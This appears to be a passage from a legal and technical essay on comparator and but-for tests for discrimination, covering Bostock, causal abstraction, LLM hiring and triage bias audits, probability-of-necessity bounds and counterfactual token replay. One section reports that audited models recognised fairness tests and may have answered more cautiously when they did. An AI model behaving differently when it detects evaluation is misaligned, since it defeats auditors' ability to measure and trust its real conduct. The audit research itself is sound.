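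The majority's comparator in *Bostock* is the law for an audit under Title VII, but an auditor can easily use the dissenters' comparator by accident. Suppose a file records the applicant's sex, the spouse's sex and a "same-sex couple" field calculated from the two. An auditor following the majority changes the applicant's sex, leaves the spouse's sex alone and recalculates the third field. An auditor who forgets to recalculate it holds sexual orientation fixed, as the dissenters would.

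### The objection that race cannot change alone

In *Bostock*, sex and orientation were connected by definition. The legal scholar and sociologist Issa Kohler-Hausmann and the philosopher Lily Hu argue that race and sex have a similarly close connection to much of what an auditor would hold fixed. If they are right, the trouble with comparators extends well beyond that case.

Their argument starts from a technical requirement of causal models. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, explain it with the Berkeley admissions case. Let S be an applicant's sex, D the department and A the admission decision. The causal graph then corresponds to two equations:

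D = f(S)

A = g(S, D)

To isolate the direct effect of sex on admission, a researcher imagines assigning every applicant to the mathematics department, then compares the decisions when the forms read "male" and when they read "female". This makes sense only if each equation describes a separate mechanism, so that setting the department leaves the rest of the system unchanged. This requirement is called *modularity*.

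Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that racial categories in the United States came from slavery, colonisation, immigration law and segregation, not from biology. On this view, segregated housing and schooling are part of what makes race the social category it is, not simply later effects of a trait people already had. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say the same of sex, and regard many of its supposed effects as "constitutive features" of it.

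If that is correct, an auditor cannot change race while holding those features fixed. Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) illustrate the objection with colours and shades before answering it in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*. Nobody can turn a red ball blue and keep it crimson. Similarly, a degree from Howard University, a historically Black institution, has a different social meaning on a white applicant's CV. Kohler-Hausmann gives the example of a man and a woman who attend the same job interview in identical dresses. The employer is comparing a conventionally dressed woman with an unconventionally dressed man.

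"Change race and nothing else" does not specify a definite change. According to Kohler-Hausmann, tests of this kind reduce race to signs such as skin colour or a name, and measure how people react to those signs. She thinks nobody can identify discrimination without first explaining what the category is and what fairness requires of people who act on it.

The objection applies to what the auditor concludes from the score, not to the arithmetic. Removing the marker from Q's file gives a score of 10 under any account of what race is, and the auditor can correctly say that the marker alone did not change the decision. To say that race did not change the decision, the auditor must also assume that living at a flagged postcode is no part of what race is, which Kohler-Hausmann and Hu dispute.

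Alvarez and Ruggieri offer their adjusted comparator as a response to Kohler-Hausmann. They accept her criticism that all-else-equal comparisons ignore how race shapes the rest of a person's life, but reject her conclusion that causal models are the wrong tool. I think this answers only half of her objection, because they build the comparator from a structural causal model that treats the protected attribute and its consequences as separate variables. They therefore still rely on the modularity that she and Hu deny.

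### Changing the signals of race

Weinberger replies that audit studies don't need to change race, because they change a signal that reliably tracks it. The tester sets the signal to the value it would have had if the applicant's race had been different, then observes the decision. In a CV experiment, the tester gives a Black applicant the kind of name a white applicant would plausibly have. The applicant is still Black, but a change in the employer's response shows that race affects decisions through what employers learn from the name.

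Weinberger compares this to the art market. A researcher can't turn a forgery into an original to find out how authenticity affects price, but can describe a genuine painting as a forgery and see what buyers offer. The value of authenticity is a social convention, yet authenticity is not the same thing as the label. Similarly, he argues, race can be a social construct without being identical to the signs people use to recognise it.

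Weinberger concedes that the method has limits. Academics staged a version of the first 2016 presidential debate with a man as Hillary Clinton and a woman as Donald Trump, both copying the candidates' words and gestures. Many people in the audience disliked the male Clinton more than the real one, and some wondered why he smiled so much. That does not prove that Clinton's gender did her no harm, because audiences judge a man's smile differently from a woman's. A fairer test might also have changed the smiling, then the tone of voice, and so on. Weinberger accepts that the causal question no longer has a clear meaning when the list of signals to change has no clear end.

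This limit is less serious for a model that reads a short form, because an auditor can list every signal in the file that the model can use. A model that scores video interviews or long personal statements is much closer to the Clinton case.

Two normative choices remain. Weinberger's simple hiring example leaves qualifications unchanged, even though they carry information about race, because he assumes that an employer may fairly consider them. The experiment cannot justify that assumption. He also suggests that discrimination may require an accurate perception of the protected attribute, so an employer who rejects a white applicant in the mistaken belief that she is Black would not have racially discriminated against her. He admits this is controversial, and in UK law direct discrimination does cover people whom the decision-maker wrongly believes to have the characteristic.

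### Treating race as a higher-level description

Mossé and colleagues think Weinberger avoids the objection by setting aside the view of race behind it. If universities, neighbourhoods and social class are all mere signals, race itself consists of very little beyond appearance and ancestry. In their own reply, they allow names and universities to be part of race, and drop the assumption that a single causal model has to contain everything.

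They start with a bird trained to peck at anything red. A detailed model of its behaviour uses exact shades, such as crimson, scarlet, cyan and turquoise, while a simpler one uses only red and blue. An *alignment* is a rule for translating the detailed model into the simpler one. Here it maps crimson and scarlet to red, and cyan and turquoise to blue. The simpler model is a legitimate abstraction if changing the colour before or after translating makes no difference. For example, changing crimson to cyan and then translating must give the same result as translating first and then changing red to blue. They call this condition *causal consistency*.

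Race, on this account, is like red, and a person's appearance, ancestry, name, schooling and social position are like the shades. Race and its components never appear as separate variables in the same model, so nobody has to change one while holding the other fixed. To change race is to change enough of the components that the person would count as belonging to another race. A CV experiment then measures the effect of race on callbacks if this equation holds:

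P(callback | do(Race₁)) − P(callback | do(Race₂)) = P(callback | do(CV₁)) − P(callback | do(CV₂))

The notation do(…) means that someone sets the variable to that value rather than observing it. The experimenter wants to know the quantity on the left and measures the one on the right by changing the name.

I find this a convincing answer to the claim that causal models cannot represent race. But the equation depends on the assumption of causal consistency. Changing "Greg" to "Jamal" and changing "Harvard" to "Howard" both make it more likely that the applicant is Black, but the two edits could have different effects on callbacks. If they do, someone has to decide how much each should count towards the effect of race, and Mossé and colleagues say that this depends partly on what makes discrimination wrong.

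They also leave open which people the auditor should compare. A CV that is typical for a man called Greg may describe very few men called Jamal. An auditor may still have a moral reason to make that comparison, for example that Black graduates of mostly white schools deserve the same chances as their white classmates. Finding no difference on one such pair does not rule out discrimination, since other comparisons may matter just as much.

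In these terms, the justices in *Bostock* disagreed partly about whether having a same-sex partner is a component of gender. If it is, changing Bostock's gender could mean comparing him with a man attracted to women.

### Whether different signals give the same answer

Researchers can partly test causal consistency by checking whether different signals of the same group have the same effect. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues did this in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026), using 14.8 million prompts to three large language models. The prompts asked whether to see a doctor about a symptom, what starting salary to request, or whether an employer was breaking the law. None of the correct answers depended on the user's race or gender.

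The researchers signalled the user's group in four ways: a first name, an explicit label such as "Black male", an earlier conversation with someone from that group and, for race, dialect. For each prompt, they measured how far each signal shifted the answer from the one given with no signal. They then correlated these shifts between signals, so a correlation of 1 would mean two signals shifted answers in the same pattern across prompts.

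The type of signal affected the answers more than the race it was meant to convey. When Black and white users were signalled in the same way, the shifts in answers had a correlation of 0.98. For the same race signalled in different ways, the average correlation was only 0.66. Names from different lists correlated at about 0.99, names and explicit labels for the same race at about 0.84, and conversation histories with the other signals at about 0.7.

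Conclusions about bias also varied with the signal. In eight of the nine combinations of three tasks and three models, at least two signals showed racial gaps in opposite directions, and the count was the same for gender. An audit using one signal would have differed from the majority of signals on the direction of the gap in 32.4 percent of cases for race and 22.6 percent for gender.

Those percentages need careful interpretation because agreement among most of the four kinds of signal doesn't establish how a model treats race. With millions of prompts, even a tiny gap can be statistically significant, so a reversal may be small. Most of the gaps for names and conversation histories were close to zero. Two of the models were small, and newer versions have replaced the third, GPT-5.2. Still, the results are strong evidence against treating one signal as a stand-in for race in general.

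Tonneau and colleagues also asked the models to guess each user's race. GPT-5.2 classed 99.3 percent of users with an explicit Black label as Black, but only 8.6 to 35.6 percent of users with Black-associated names, depending on the list. An auditor who swaps names and finds no difference may therefore have learned only that the model did not connect the names with race. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a test by Vohra and Ravikiran that changed only names in hiring, lending and medical triage. None of its 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple testing. Asking for a rating instead of a ranking made about as much difference as the demographic changes.

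The models' guesses about users' race offer some support for Greiner and Rubin's focus on perception. When GPT-5.2 classed a user as Black rather than white, it suggested a salary about $1,239 higher, while the race the signal was meant to convey had no clear effect of its own. But perception cannot be the whole explanation, because one model's answers changed with dialect even though it never classed speakers of that dialect as Black. Asking a model to guess a user's race also gives only indirect evidence of what influenced its other answers.

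Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several realistic signals and reporting the results for each one separately, along with the range. This is better for an auditor than an average, which could hide two signals with opposite effects.

### Separating a gender label from a name

Many paired tests change two signals at once, for example by replacing a woman called Keisha with a man who has a man's name. If the decision changes, the auditor cannot tell which edit caused it. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested the edits separately in hospital triage, where staff decide how urgently each patient needs care. The study gave language models 9,346 pairs of cases based on real emergency records from Boston and asked for an urgency level from 1 (most urgent) to 5.

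The main test changed both the gender and the first name. One follow-up changed only the gender, so Keisha became a 59-year-old man still called Keisha. Another changed only the name, to one from the same gender and racial group, such as Aaliyah. Symptoms, vital signs, history and medicines stayed the same throughout, which makes this an all-else-equal comparison. Young and Matthews excluded from the pairs 22 cases involving pregnancy, prostate problems and similar conditions, because no plausible comparator of the other sex existed.

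The table gives the results for DeepSeek-V3.1, one of two models given the separate tests. The flip rate is the share of pairs in which the urgency level changed. The last column is the number of flips that made the female version less urgent divided by the number that made the male version less urgent, so 1 means both happened equally often. Where both versions have the same gender, the ratio shows only whether flips were more common in one direction.

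| Change | Flip rate | Ratio of flips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gender and name | 12.0% | 2.15 |
| Gender only | 11.0% | 1.57 |
| Name only, same gender and race | 9.9% | 1.02 |
| Name, age and gender removed from both versions | 11.9% | 1.00 |

In the last row, those details are gone and the two versions of a case should be the same text, yet DeepSeek still gave them different levels 11.9 percent of the time. Most of the 12 percent in the main test could therefore be random variation between runs. The evidence that gender mattered is the direction of the flips. When only the gender label changed, clearly more flips went against women than against men, and changing the name as well increased the imbalance. It was greatest for chest pain, where the main test produced 91 flips against women and 10 against men.

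Results for the other model, Gemini-3-Flash, are harder to interpret. The combined change had a ratio of 1.34, but changing only the gender had a ratio of 1.00. Young and Matthews conclude that the bias came from the name and gender acting together, but they ran the main test through one online service and the separate tests through another. The separate tests had flip rates of 18 to 19 percent, whichever details they changed, compared with 11.7 percent in the main test. The change of service may explain much of that difference, so an auditor who wants to separate two signals should run every version of the file on the same system.

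## Running a but-for test on a model

A protected attribute is a but-for cause of a rejection if the model rejects the applicant's real file and accepts the same file with the attribute changed. Write f(a, m, z) for the model's decision, where *a* is group membership (1 for the protected group, 0 otherwise), *m* is the postcode and *z* is everything else in the file. With the postcode held fixed, group membership caused a rejection when

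f(1, m, z) = reject and f(0, m, z) = accept

The original decision already shows that the model rejected the applicant. To find out whether it would have accepted the applicant without the group marker, the auditor has to run the model again. For the four applicants in the invented hiring model, this means removing the 4 points for the group marker and leaving everything else unchanged.

| Applicant | Original score | Score without the marker | New decision | But-for cause? |
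| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | 11 | 7 | Accept | Yes |
| Q | 14 | 10 | Reject | No |
| R | 23 | 19 | Reject | No |
| S | 16 | 12 | Reject | No |

The model penalises all four applicants equally for their group, but the penalty changes the decision only for P. An auditor who let Q's postcode change with the group would get a different answer, so the report should state which fields stayed fixed.

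### Full access and query access

An auditor with the code and the stored files can test every past decision. The auditor first runs each file unchanged to check that the model reproduces the recorded result. Vendors update their models, and if a new version accepts P's original file, testing that version won't show why the old one rejected it. The auditor then finds every place where group membership enters the calculation, including fields the software derives from it, changes them all together, and runs the file again.

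When a model is a simple formula, the auditor can identify the but-for cases from a list of scores without rerunning the model. Here, removing the marker always subtracts 4 points, so it reverses a group member's rejection if the original score was between 10 and 13.

Many auditors have only query access, so they can only submit files and see the answers. They have to rely on paired tests, submitting both versions of a file under the same settings and in random order. They should also submit some files twice without changes, and some pairs that differ only in an irrelevant detail such as a hobby. These controls show how often the decision changes for reasons unrelated to the group. If the system ranks candidates against each other, auditors also have to keep the other candidates the same.

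An auditor with only query access sees the model's decision but not how close it was. Without the marker, Q falls one point short of passing and R falls ten points short, but the auditor sees "reject" for both.

### Score gaps and flip rates

The marker adds 4 points to every applicant's score, so the mean score gap between the two versions is 4. One decision in four changes, so the flip rate is 25 percent. If all four applicants had R's file, the mean gap would still be 4, but the flip rate would be zero. The score gap measures how much the attribute changes the score, while a but-for finding also depends on how close each applicant's score was to the threshold.

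Ranking systems complicate this further, because a small change in score can move a candidate past many others or past none. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) tested a ranking system on 100 invented candidates for five jobs, adding signals of characteristics such as sex, age and disability. Score changes and shortlists stayed within the researchers' preset limits for every signal. Measures of rank movement and ranking quality gave some borderline results, but one of these was for the neutral version, which had no demographic signal.

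Averages can also hide flips completely. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 language models on 24,024 pairs of job candidates each. They wrote four pairs for each of about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States. The candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. Each model played a hiring manager, saw one candidate at a time, and answered "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone interview.

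Let *n* be the number of pairs, *b* the number in which only the White-named candidate advanced, and *c* the number in which only the Black-named candidate did. Then:

flip rate = (b + c) / n

gap in acceptance rates = (b − c) / n

The table gives both measures for six of the models. A positive gap favours White names.

| Model | Only White name advanced (b) | Only Black name advanced (c) | Flip rate | Gap (points) |
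| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 953 | 443 | 5.8% | +2.12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,460 | 2,183 | 15.2% | −3.01 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 1,382 | 1,421 | 11.7% | −0.16 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 543 | 792 | 5.6% | −1.04 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 871 | 904 | 7.4% | −0.14 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 193 | 354 | 2.3% | −0.67 |

GPT-oss-120b changed its decision in 2,803 pairs, five times as many as Gemma-4-31B. But its changes in each direction nearly cancelled out, so it had the smaller gap. An auditor who reported only the gap would rank GPT-oss-120b as the fairer model.

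Gao and colleagues used McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results, which ignores the pairs that agree:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

A test statistic above 3.84 is significant at the 5 percent level. Gemma-4-31B scores about 47 and GPT-oss-120b about 0.5. The test only detects flips that favour one side, so it would miss even a large number that split equally between the two directions.

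Equal numbers of flips in each direction don't cancel out legally, because Title VII protects each individual. A Black applicant whom the model rejected because of race still has a claim if it also rejected a white applicant because of race. But an audit shouldn't count all 2,803 flips as racial discrimination, because every pair in the race test set a Black name against a white one, and so the test doesn't show how often two names from the same group would produce different answers. In Young and Matthews's triage study, replacing a name with another of the same gender and race changed 9.9 percent of one model's decisions.

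GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, was the only model that significantly favoured White names. Of the 13 later models, seven favoured Black names at the 1 percent level. Two more did so at the 5 percent level, but not after correction for the testing of many models. The other four showed no clear gap. The pattern for gender was similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while 10 of the 12 later models tested favoured women, Claude 3 Haiku by as much as 5.80 points.

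Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal across model generations and suggest that later training to make models behave better may have caused it. The evidence that newer models don't favour White names is strong for this kind of test. The evidence for the reversal and its cause is weaker, because the study included only one model from 2023 and did not compare models with and without that training.

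### When the same file gets different answers

Language models usually choose each word at random from weighted options, so the same file can pass on one run and fail on the next. Suppose a model rejects an applicant's file in 60 percent of runs, and rejects the version without the protected attribute in 45 percent. The applicant's file was run once and rejected. The *probability of necessity*, a term from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is the chance that this rejection would not have happened without the attribute.

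An auditor could apply the same set of random draws to both versions of the file. If, out of 100 such sets, 60 lead the model to reject the original and 45 lead it to reject the edited version, the totals alone don't show how many lead it to reject both. That number is at most 45, so at least 15 of the 60 rejections depend on the attribute. The model accepts the edited version with the other 55 sets, so at most 55 of the 60 rejections could depend on the attribute.

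| Outcome in 100 sets of draws | Attribute matters least | Attribute matters most |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reject both versions | 45 | 5 |
| Reject only the original | 15 | 55 |
| Reject only the edited version | 0 | 40 |
| Accept both versions | 40 | 0 |
| Probability of necessity | 15/60 = 0.25 | 55/60 ≈ 0.92 |

Both columns match the observed rates exactly, so more runs of the same kind could never show which is right. Write p₁ for the rejection rate with the attribute, p₀ for the rate without it and PN for the probability of necessity. The general bounds are then:

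max(0, p₁ − p₀) / p₁ ≤ PN ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀) / p₁

Tian and Pearl (2013) proved in *Probabilities of Causation* that these bounds are the tightest possible without further assumptions or data. The bounds require that the two conditions differ only in the attribute, which is true here because the auditor sets the attribute and leaves the rest of the file alone.

If the attribute never helps an applicant, the model never rejects only the edited version under any set of draws. That leaves only the first column, so the probability is exactly 0.25. Tian and Pearl call this assumption monotonicity. An auditor needs evidence for it, since Gao and colleagues found that names helped some candidates and hurt others in every model they tested.

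When the attribute raises the rejection rate, the lower bound simplifies to 1 − p₀/p₁. If the attribute doubles the rate, for example from 30 to 60 percent, the bound is one half. At most 30 of the 60 rejections per 100 applicants could also have happened without the attribute, so at least 30 depended on it.

American courts have often required a doubled risk before holding a defendant responsible, because civil claims must be shown to be more likely true than not. Tian and Pearl point out that this rule is conservative. A rise from 45 to 60 percent fails it, yet the probability of necessity could still be as high as 0.92. A claim that fails to show a doubled rate is therefore unproven but may still be true.

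The rates also have margins of error. With 100 runs of each version, a measured gap of 15 points has a 95 percent margin of about 14 points either way. With 1,000 runs of each, the margin falls to about 4 points.

An average over many people can also mislead about those who were harmed. Tian and Pearl illustrate this with invented data on a drug. In an experiment, 16 in 1,000 patients die with the drug and 14 in 1,000 die without it, which suggests that the drug causes only an eighth of the deaths among people who take it. But when patients choose for themselves and half take the drug, 15 in 1,000 die overall. If nobody took it, 14 in 1,000 would die, so the drug causes one death per 1,000 patients. The people who chose the drug also account for one death per 1,000 patients overall, so the drug caused all of their deaths.

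An average over test CVs may be wrong for the people who actually applied, so an auditor investigating one rejection should rerun that applicant's own file. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) shows that partial knowledge of the causal structure can narrow the bounds on the probability of causation.

When a model gives the same answer every time, paired files remove most of this uncertainty. GPT-3.5-turbo rejected about 10 percent of Black-named candidates and 8 percent of White-named ones. From those rates alone, an auditor could conclude only that the name was necessary to at least a fifth of the rejections of Black-named candidates. In the paired files, 953 of the roughly 2,400 rejected Black-named candidates advanced under the White name, so the name was necessary to about 40 percent of those rejections.

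### Replaying the random draws

A computer's random choices come from a generator whose state an auditor can save. This makes it possible to apply the same draws to both versions of a file, which was only imaginary in the table of 100 sets. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, developed a way to do this. The model assigns a probability pₜ to each token *t*, a word or part of a word that could come next. The sampler, the part of the software that makes the choice, adds a random number uₜ to the logarithm of each probability and picks the token with the highest total:

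next token = the *t* with the largest value of log pₜ + uₜ

The random numbers come from a Gumbel distribution, so each token is sampled with the probability the model assigns it. The auditor saves the random number generator's state at every step, edits the input, and reruns the model with the same random numbers.

For a one-word verdict with rejection rates of 60 and 45 percent, this method gives a probability of necessity of exactly 0.25. Editing the file lowers the total for "reject" and raises the total for "accept", so some rejections become acceptances but no acceptance can become a rejection, and monotonicity holds. The auditor also gets a yes-or-no answer for the run that decided the applicant's case.

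That precision comes from an assumption about the sampler. Another sampler could draw a number between 0 and 1, reject the original file if the number is below 0.60, and reject the edited file if it is above 0.55. The rejection rates would still be 60 and 45 percent, but only draws between 0.55 and 0.60 would reject both versions, so the probability of necessity would be about 0.92. Nobody is likely to build a hiring tool this way, but ordinary test runs could not rule it out. Chatzi and colleagues note that, in general, the answer depends on how the sampler works. A replay therefore explains a real rejection only if it uses the deployed system's own sampler and the draws from that run.

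The replay can also go wrong in practice. According to Chatzi and colleagues, reusing the initial random seed is not enough when the two inputs have different lengths. Many systems discard unlikely tokens before sampling, which may break the guarantee that a choice stays the same if it becomes more probable. If a model writes out its reasoning before the verdict, changing an early word can change the rest of the text, and that guarantee may no longer hold for the final decision.

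*Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses replay to generate alternative versions of student writing, with a setting that controls how strongly the original random numbers influence the new text. An auditor could use such a setting to make the counterfactual more or less similar to the original, so the audit report should state its value.

Replay can be useful even when an auditor doesn't need an answer about one applicant. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) found that giving different models the same random draws can reduce the number of samples needed to compare them reliably. An auditor comparing two versions of a file may also need fewer samples.

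### An audit that found no bias

In Martin Lukk's study of charitable aid, models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) followed this up in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, testing whether the same thing happened in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.

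The researchers took 12 profiles in each of three fields and tested each profile under 40 names, which signalled White, Black, Hispanic or Asian men and women. The models rated a profile from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision, or ranked four profiles with ties allowed. The 36 planned comparisons covered Black, Hispanic, Asian and female applicants in each field and format. None was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. In hiring decisions, the gap for Black names was −0.2 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from −0.5 to +0.2.

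A null result is informative only if the audit could have found a real effect. To check this, Vohra and Ravikiran planted artificial disparities in the triage rankings. They estimated a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, and one of 0.25 as 0.19. They estimated disparities of 0.10 and 0.05 as 0.08 and 0.03, but neither of these estimates was distinguishable from zero.

The audit was much more sensitive in some formats than others. For hiring decisions, it had an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of about half a percentage point. For hiring rankings, the smallest gap it could detect with the same probability was a quarter of a rank position, nearly four times the largest ranking penalty in Lukk's study (0.067 positions).

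Vohra and Ravikiran therefore collected more hiring rankings and ruled out a penalty above 0.052 positions for Black names. They disclose that they decided to collect more rankings after seeing the first result. In lending and triage, the detection limits were still 0.132 and 0.232 positions, so a penalty as large as Lukk's could have gone undetected.

Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 positions, about twice the largest demographic effect on the same measure, although the difference between the two effects was within the margin of error. An auditor who always listed the White-named candidate first could easily mistake this order effect for racial bias.

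The models also identified some of the tests as tests. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed them four copies of one profile under names from different races, they always ranked all four equally. Asked afterwards what the request was for, they described 89 percent of these sets as tests of fairness or bias. They also tied every set in which the copies differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, and described those sets as fairness tests just as often. The ties don't prove equal treatment, since they could reflect caution during a test or simply the fact that the applications were otherwise identical.

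To avoid this problem, Vohra and Ravikiran mixed profiles of different quality and balanced the names across them. The models then described only 2 percent of the sets as fairness tests. When the question included a list of possible purposes, the figure rose to 70 percent, but it was 74 percent for similar sets with no demographic contrast. An auditor who wants to know whether a model has recognised a test should therefore ask an open question.

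Vohra and Ravikiran also report a mistake in one of their own checks. Rewording the instructions seemed to lower the ratings of applicants with Black-sounding names by 0.32 points, but those applicants had been given weaker applications. On matched applications, the effect was −0.01 points. Paired tests are meant to prevent this error, but it can return whenever an auditor analyses only some of the pairs.

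### Whether the two audits conflict

Neither audit found a recent model that clearly favours White names, but their results differ on whether recent models favour Black names. Gao and colleagues found that seven did, typically by about one percentage point, whereas Vohra and Ravikiran's results largely rule out an average advantage above 0.2 points in hiring decisions.

The choice of models explains some of this. Only Qwen3.5-397B was in both audits. It favoured Black names by 1.04 points in the first, and its hiring ratings in the second favoured them by 0.03 standard deviations, with an interval that just reached zero. Its yes-or-no decisions can't be compared directly, because Vohra and Ravikiran break down only ratings and rankings by model. Differences in the models' ages are not enough to explain the rest, because the newest model in Gao and colleagues' audit, GLM-5.1 from April 2026,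 favoured Black names by 1.60 points.

The profiles may matter more, because a name can change a decision only if the candidate is near the model's threshold, as P was. The 12 hiring profiles may have included few borderline cases, and repeating the profiles under 40 names would not add any. Gao and colleagues wrote new candidates for thousands of jobs, so they probably included many more borderline cases.

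A less likely explanation is that the models recognized the test. Gao and colleagues showed them one candidate at a time. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked an open question about such requests, the models never described them as fairness tests.

Running both sets of profiles on the same models, with extra pairs of names from the same group, would settle much of the disagreement. An auditor can't use either study to clear a hiring product, because both used short prompts and mostly switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, and a deployed product may do neither.

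### Eyer's case for but-for causation

In *The But-For Theory of Anti-Discrimination Law*, Eyer (2021) argues that but-for causation should be the central test for disparate treatment. She says courts have long confused treating people differently with *intending* to do so, and have created technical rules that defeat claims before anyone decides whether discrimination happened. She would replace those rules with one factual question for the jury: would the outcome have been different but for the protected attribute?

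Her main example is a nurse named Wallace, whose hospital fired her shortly before her third maternity leave. Wallace had replaced a feeding tube without proper orders and falsely recorded that a doctor had approved it. But other nurses had kept their jobs after similar mistakes, and a colleague testified that when asked about the firing, Wallace's supervisor began by saying that Wallace had been pregnant three times in three years.

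A jury found for Wallace, but the trial court set the verdict aside and gave judgment to the hospital. An appeals court upheld that decision, ruling that the other nurses' mistakes were not similar enough and dismissing the supervisor's comment as a "stray remark". Under Eyer's approach, the verdict would have stood, because a reasonable jury could conclude that the hospital would have kept a nurse who made the same mistakes but was not pregnant.

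Eyer once supported the motivating-factor test and in 2013 joined a brief defending it. She now thinks it has disappointed its supporters. Charles Sullivan found that plaintiffs who rely on it win no more often than others. Plaintiffs' lawyers also fear that a jury will accept both the motivating factor and the same-decision defence, leaving their clients with almost nothing. The word "motivating" could also lead courts to require conscious intent, which would be a serious problem for anyone challenging a scoring formula.

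Eyer answers the objection that nobody can be certain what would have happened by saying that civil courts only need to decide what is more likely than not. She limits this answer to cases where the proof of causation is not purely statistical, which may exclude a model with random outputs. With rejection rates of 60 and 45 percent, the probability of necessity could be above or below one half, and there may be no witness or supervisor's remark to settle which.

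Eyer also applies the test to the adoption of policies. A voter ID law would fail it if legislators would not have passed the law had its burden fallen mainly on white voters. An auditor can't test this by editing files. Re-running Q's application shows how the postcode affects the score, but whether the employer would have kept the postcode penalty if it mostly affected white applicants depends on the people who approved the model.

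### Krishnamurthi's reply

Krishnamurthi (2022), in *Not the Standard You're Looking For*, shares Eyer's aims but argues that the but-for test misses some discrimination and condemns some legitimate policies. His clearest example is an employer that refuses to employ bisexual people. If the employer fires a bisexual man, applying the test means changing his sex while keeping his attraction to both men and women. The employer would also fire a bisexual woman, so sex was not a but-for cause. Yet after *Bostock*, firing someone for being bisexual ought to be sex discrimination, just as firing someone for being gay is.

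Under a but-for test, a decision can also qualify as racial discrimination when few people would call it that. Suppose a white employee claims to be Black on an optional diversity form, and the employer fires him for lying. If he had been Black, the answer would have been true and he would have kept his job, so his race was a but-for cause of the firing. Krishnamurthi makes a similar argument about a white employee fired for calling a Black colleague a slur that the employer would not treat as racist if a Black speaker used it.

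Affirmative action is a harder case, because it deliberately uses race or sex to change who gets a job. Eyer argues that courts already treat explicit racial preferences as disparate treatment, so her test would add little legal risk for these policies. She thinks it could even protect policies that pursue integration without classifying individuals, such as choosing a site for a new school. Krishnamurthi doubts this, because a district with a different racial make-up would choose a different site. If the test allows that choice, it could also allow a site chosen to keep pupils apart.

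He would have judges weigh a law's text, purpose and history along with present moral commitments, and he notes that Eyer herself relies on several of these. Judges can handle his examples this way. Auditors can't calculate the result, but they can use the examples to design better tests. A hiring model that rejected all bisexual applicants would have a flip rate of zero when an auditor changed only the applicants' sex, so the audit should also change sexual orientation directly.

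## Testing whether the attribute was one reason among several

In the invented hiring model, group membership was not a but-for cause of applicant R's rejection, because R's failed skills test and missing licence were enough without it. A but-for audit would give the same answer if the group penalty were 40 points instead of 4. Either way, the model counts group membership against R, and many people would call that discrimination even though it did not change the result.

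Tort lawyers, who deal with compensation for injuries, have a standard example of this problem. Two people carelessly start separate fires, which merge and destroy a lodge. Either fire alone would have destroyed it, so neither is a but-for cause, yet almost nobody accepts that both people should escape liability. Bavli (2021) argues in *Cause and Effect in Antidiscrimination Law* that many discrimination cases have the same structure. For example, an employer who specifically wants a man promotes one over Lisa, who is also far less qualified than he is. Under the but-for test, the employer's preference for men did not cause Lisa to lose the promotion.

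Unlike either fire, which could have destroyed the lodge by itself, the 4 points in R's case could never cause a rejection on their own. To compare such cases, an auditor needs to describe how strong each reason was.

### Motives that add up to a threshold

Verstein (2018), in *The Jurisprudence of Mixed Motives*, represents motives as quantities. Let A be the strength of a person's lawful motives and B the strength of the unlawful ones. The person acts when

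A + B ≥ 1

An employer might forgive an employee's absences or suppress a dislike of the employee's ethnicity if only one were present, yet fire the employee when both are. In that case A and B are each below 1 but together exceed it. Another employer might have two motives that are each above 1, like the two fires.

Verstein found that courts in many areas of law use just four standards for mixed motives, out of more than a thousand that the model could define. Assuming that the person did act, the unlawful motive counts if it meets the relevant condition:

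- **Primary motive (B > A):** the unlawful motive was the stronger one. Courts use this standard when legislators draw electoral districts partly by race.
- **But-for motive (A < 1):** the lawful motives would not have been enough. It applies when a public school fires a teacher partly for political speech.
- **Sole motive (A = 0):** there was no lawful motive. Courts use it to decide whether Congress ended someone's benefits purely as a punishment.
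- **Any motive (B > 0):** the unlawful motive was present at all. In US health law, a payment for referring Medicare patients is illegal even if the payer also had a lawful purpose.

The hiring model works the same way, with a threshold of 10 instead of 1. Dividing its points by 10 gives the strengths in this table, which treats everything except the group marker as lawful.

| Applicant | Unlawful (B) | Lawful (A) | Primary | But-for | Sole | Any |
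| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | 0.4 | 0.7 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Q | 0.4 | 1.0 | No | No | No | Yes |
| R | 0.4 | 1.9 | No | No | No | Yes |
| S | 0.4 | 1.2 | No | No | No | Yes |

No applicant could meet the primary or sole standard under this rule, because the marker contributes only 0.4 and any rejection needs at least 0.6 from lawful factors. If Q's postcode also counted as unlawful, A and B would both be 0.7, and Q would meet the but-for standard.

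The standards also require different evidence. To apply the but-for standard, an auditor only has to check whether the lawful points total at least 10. If they do not and the model still rejected the applicant, the marker must have supplied the missing points. The "any motive" standard requires only evidence about the marker, while the primary standard requires measuring both the marker and the lawful factors.

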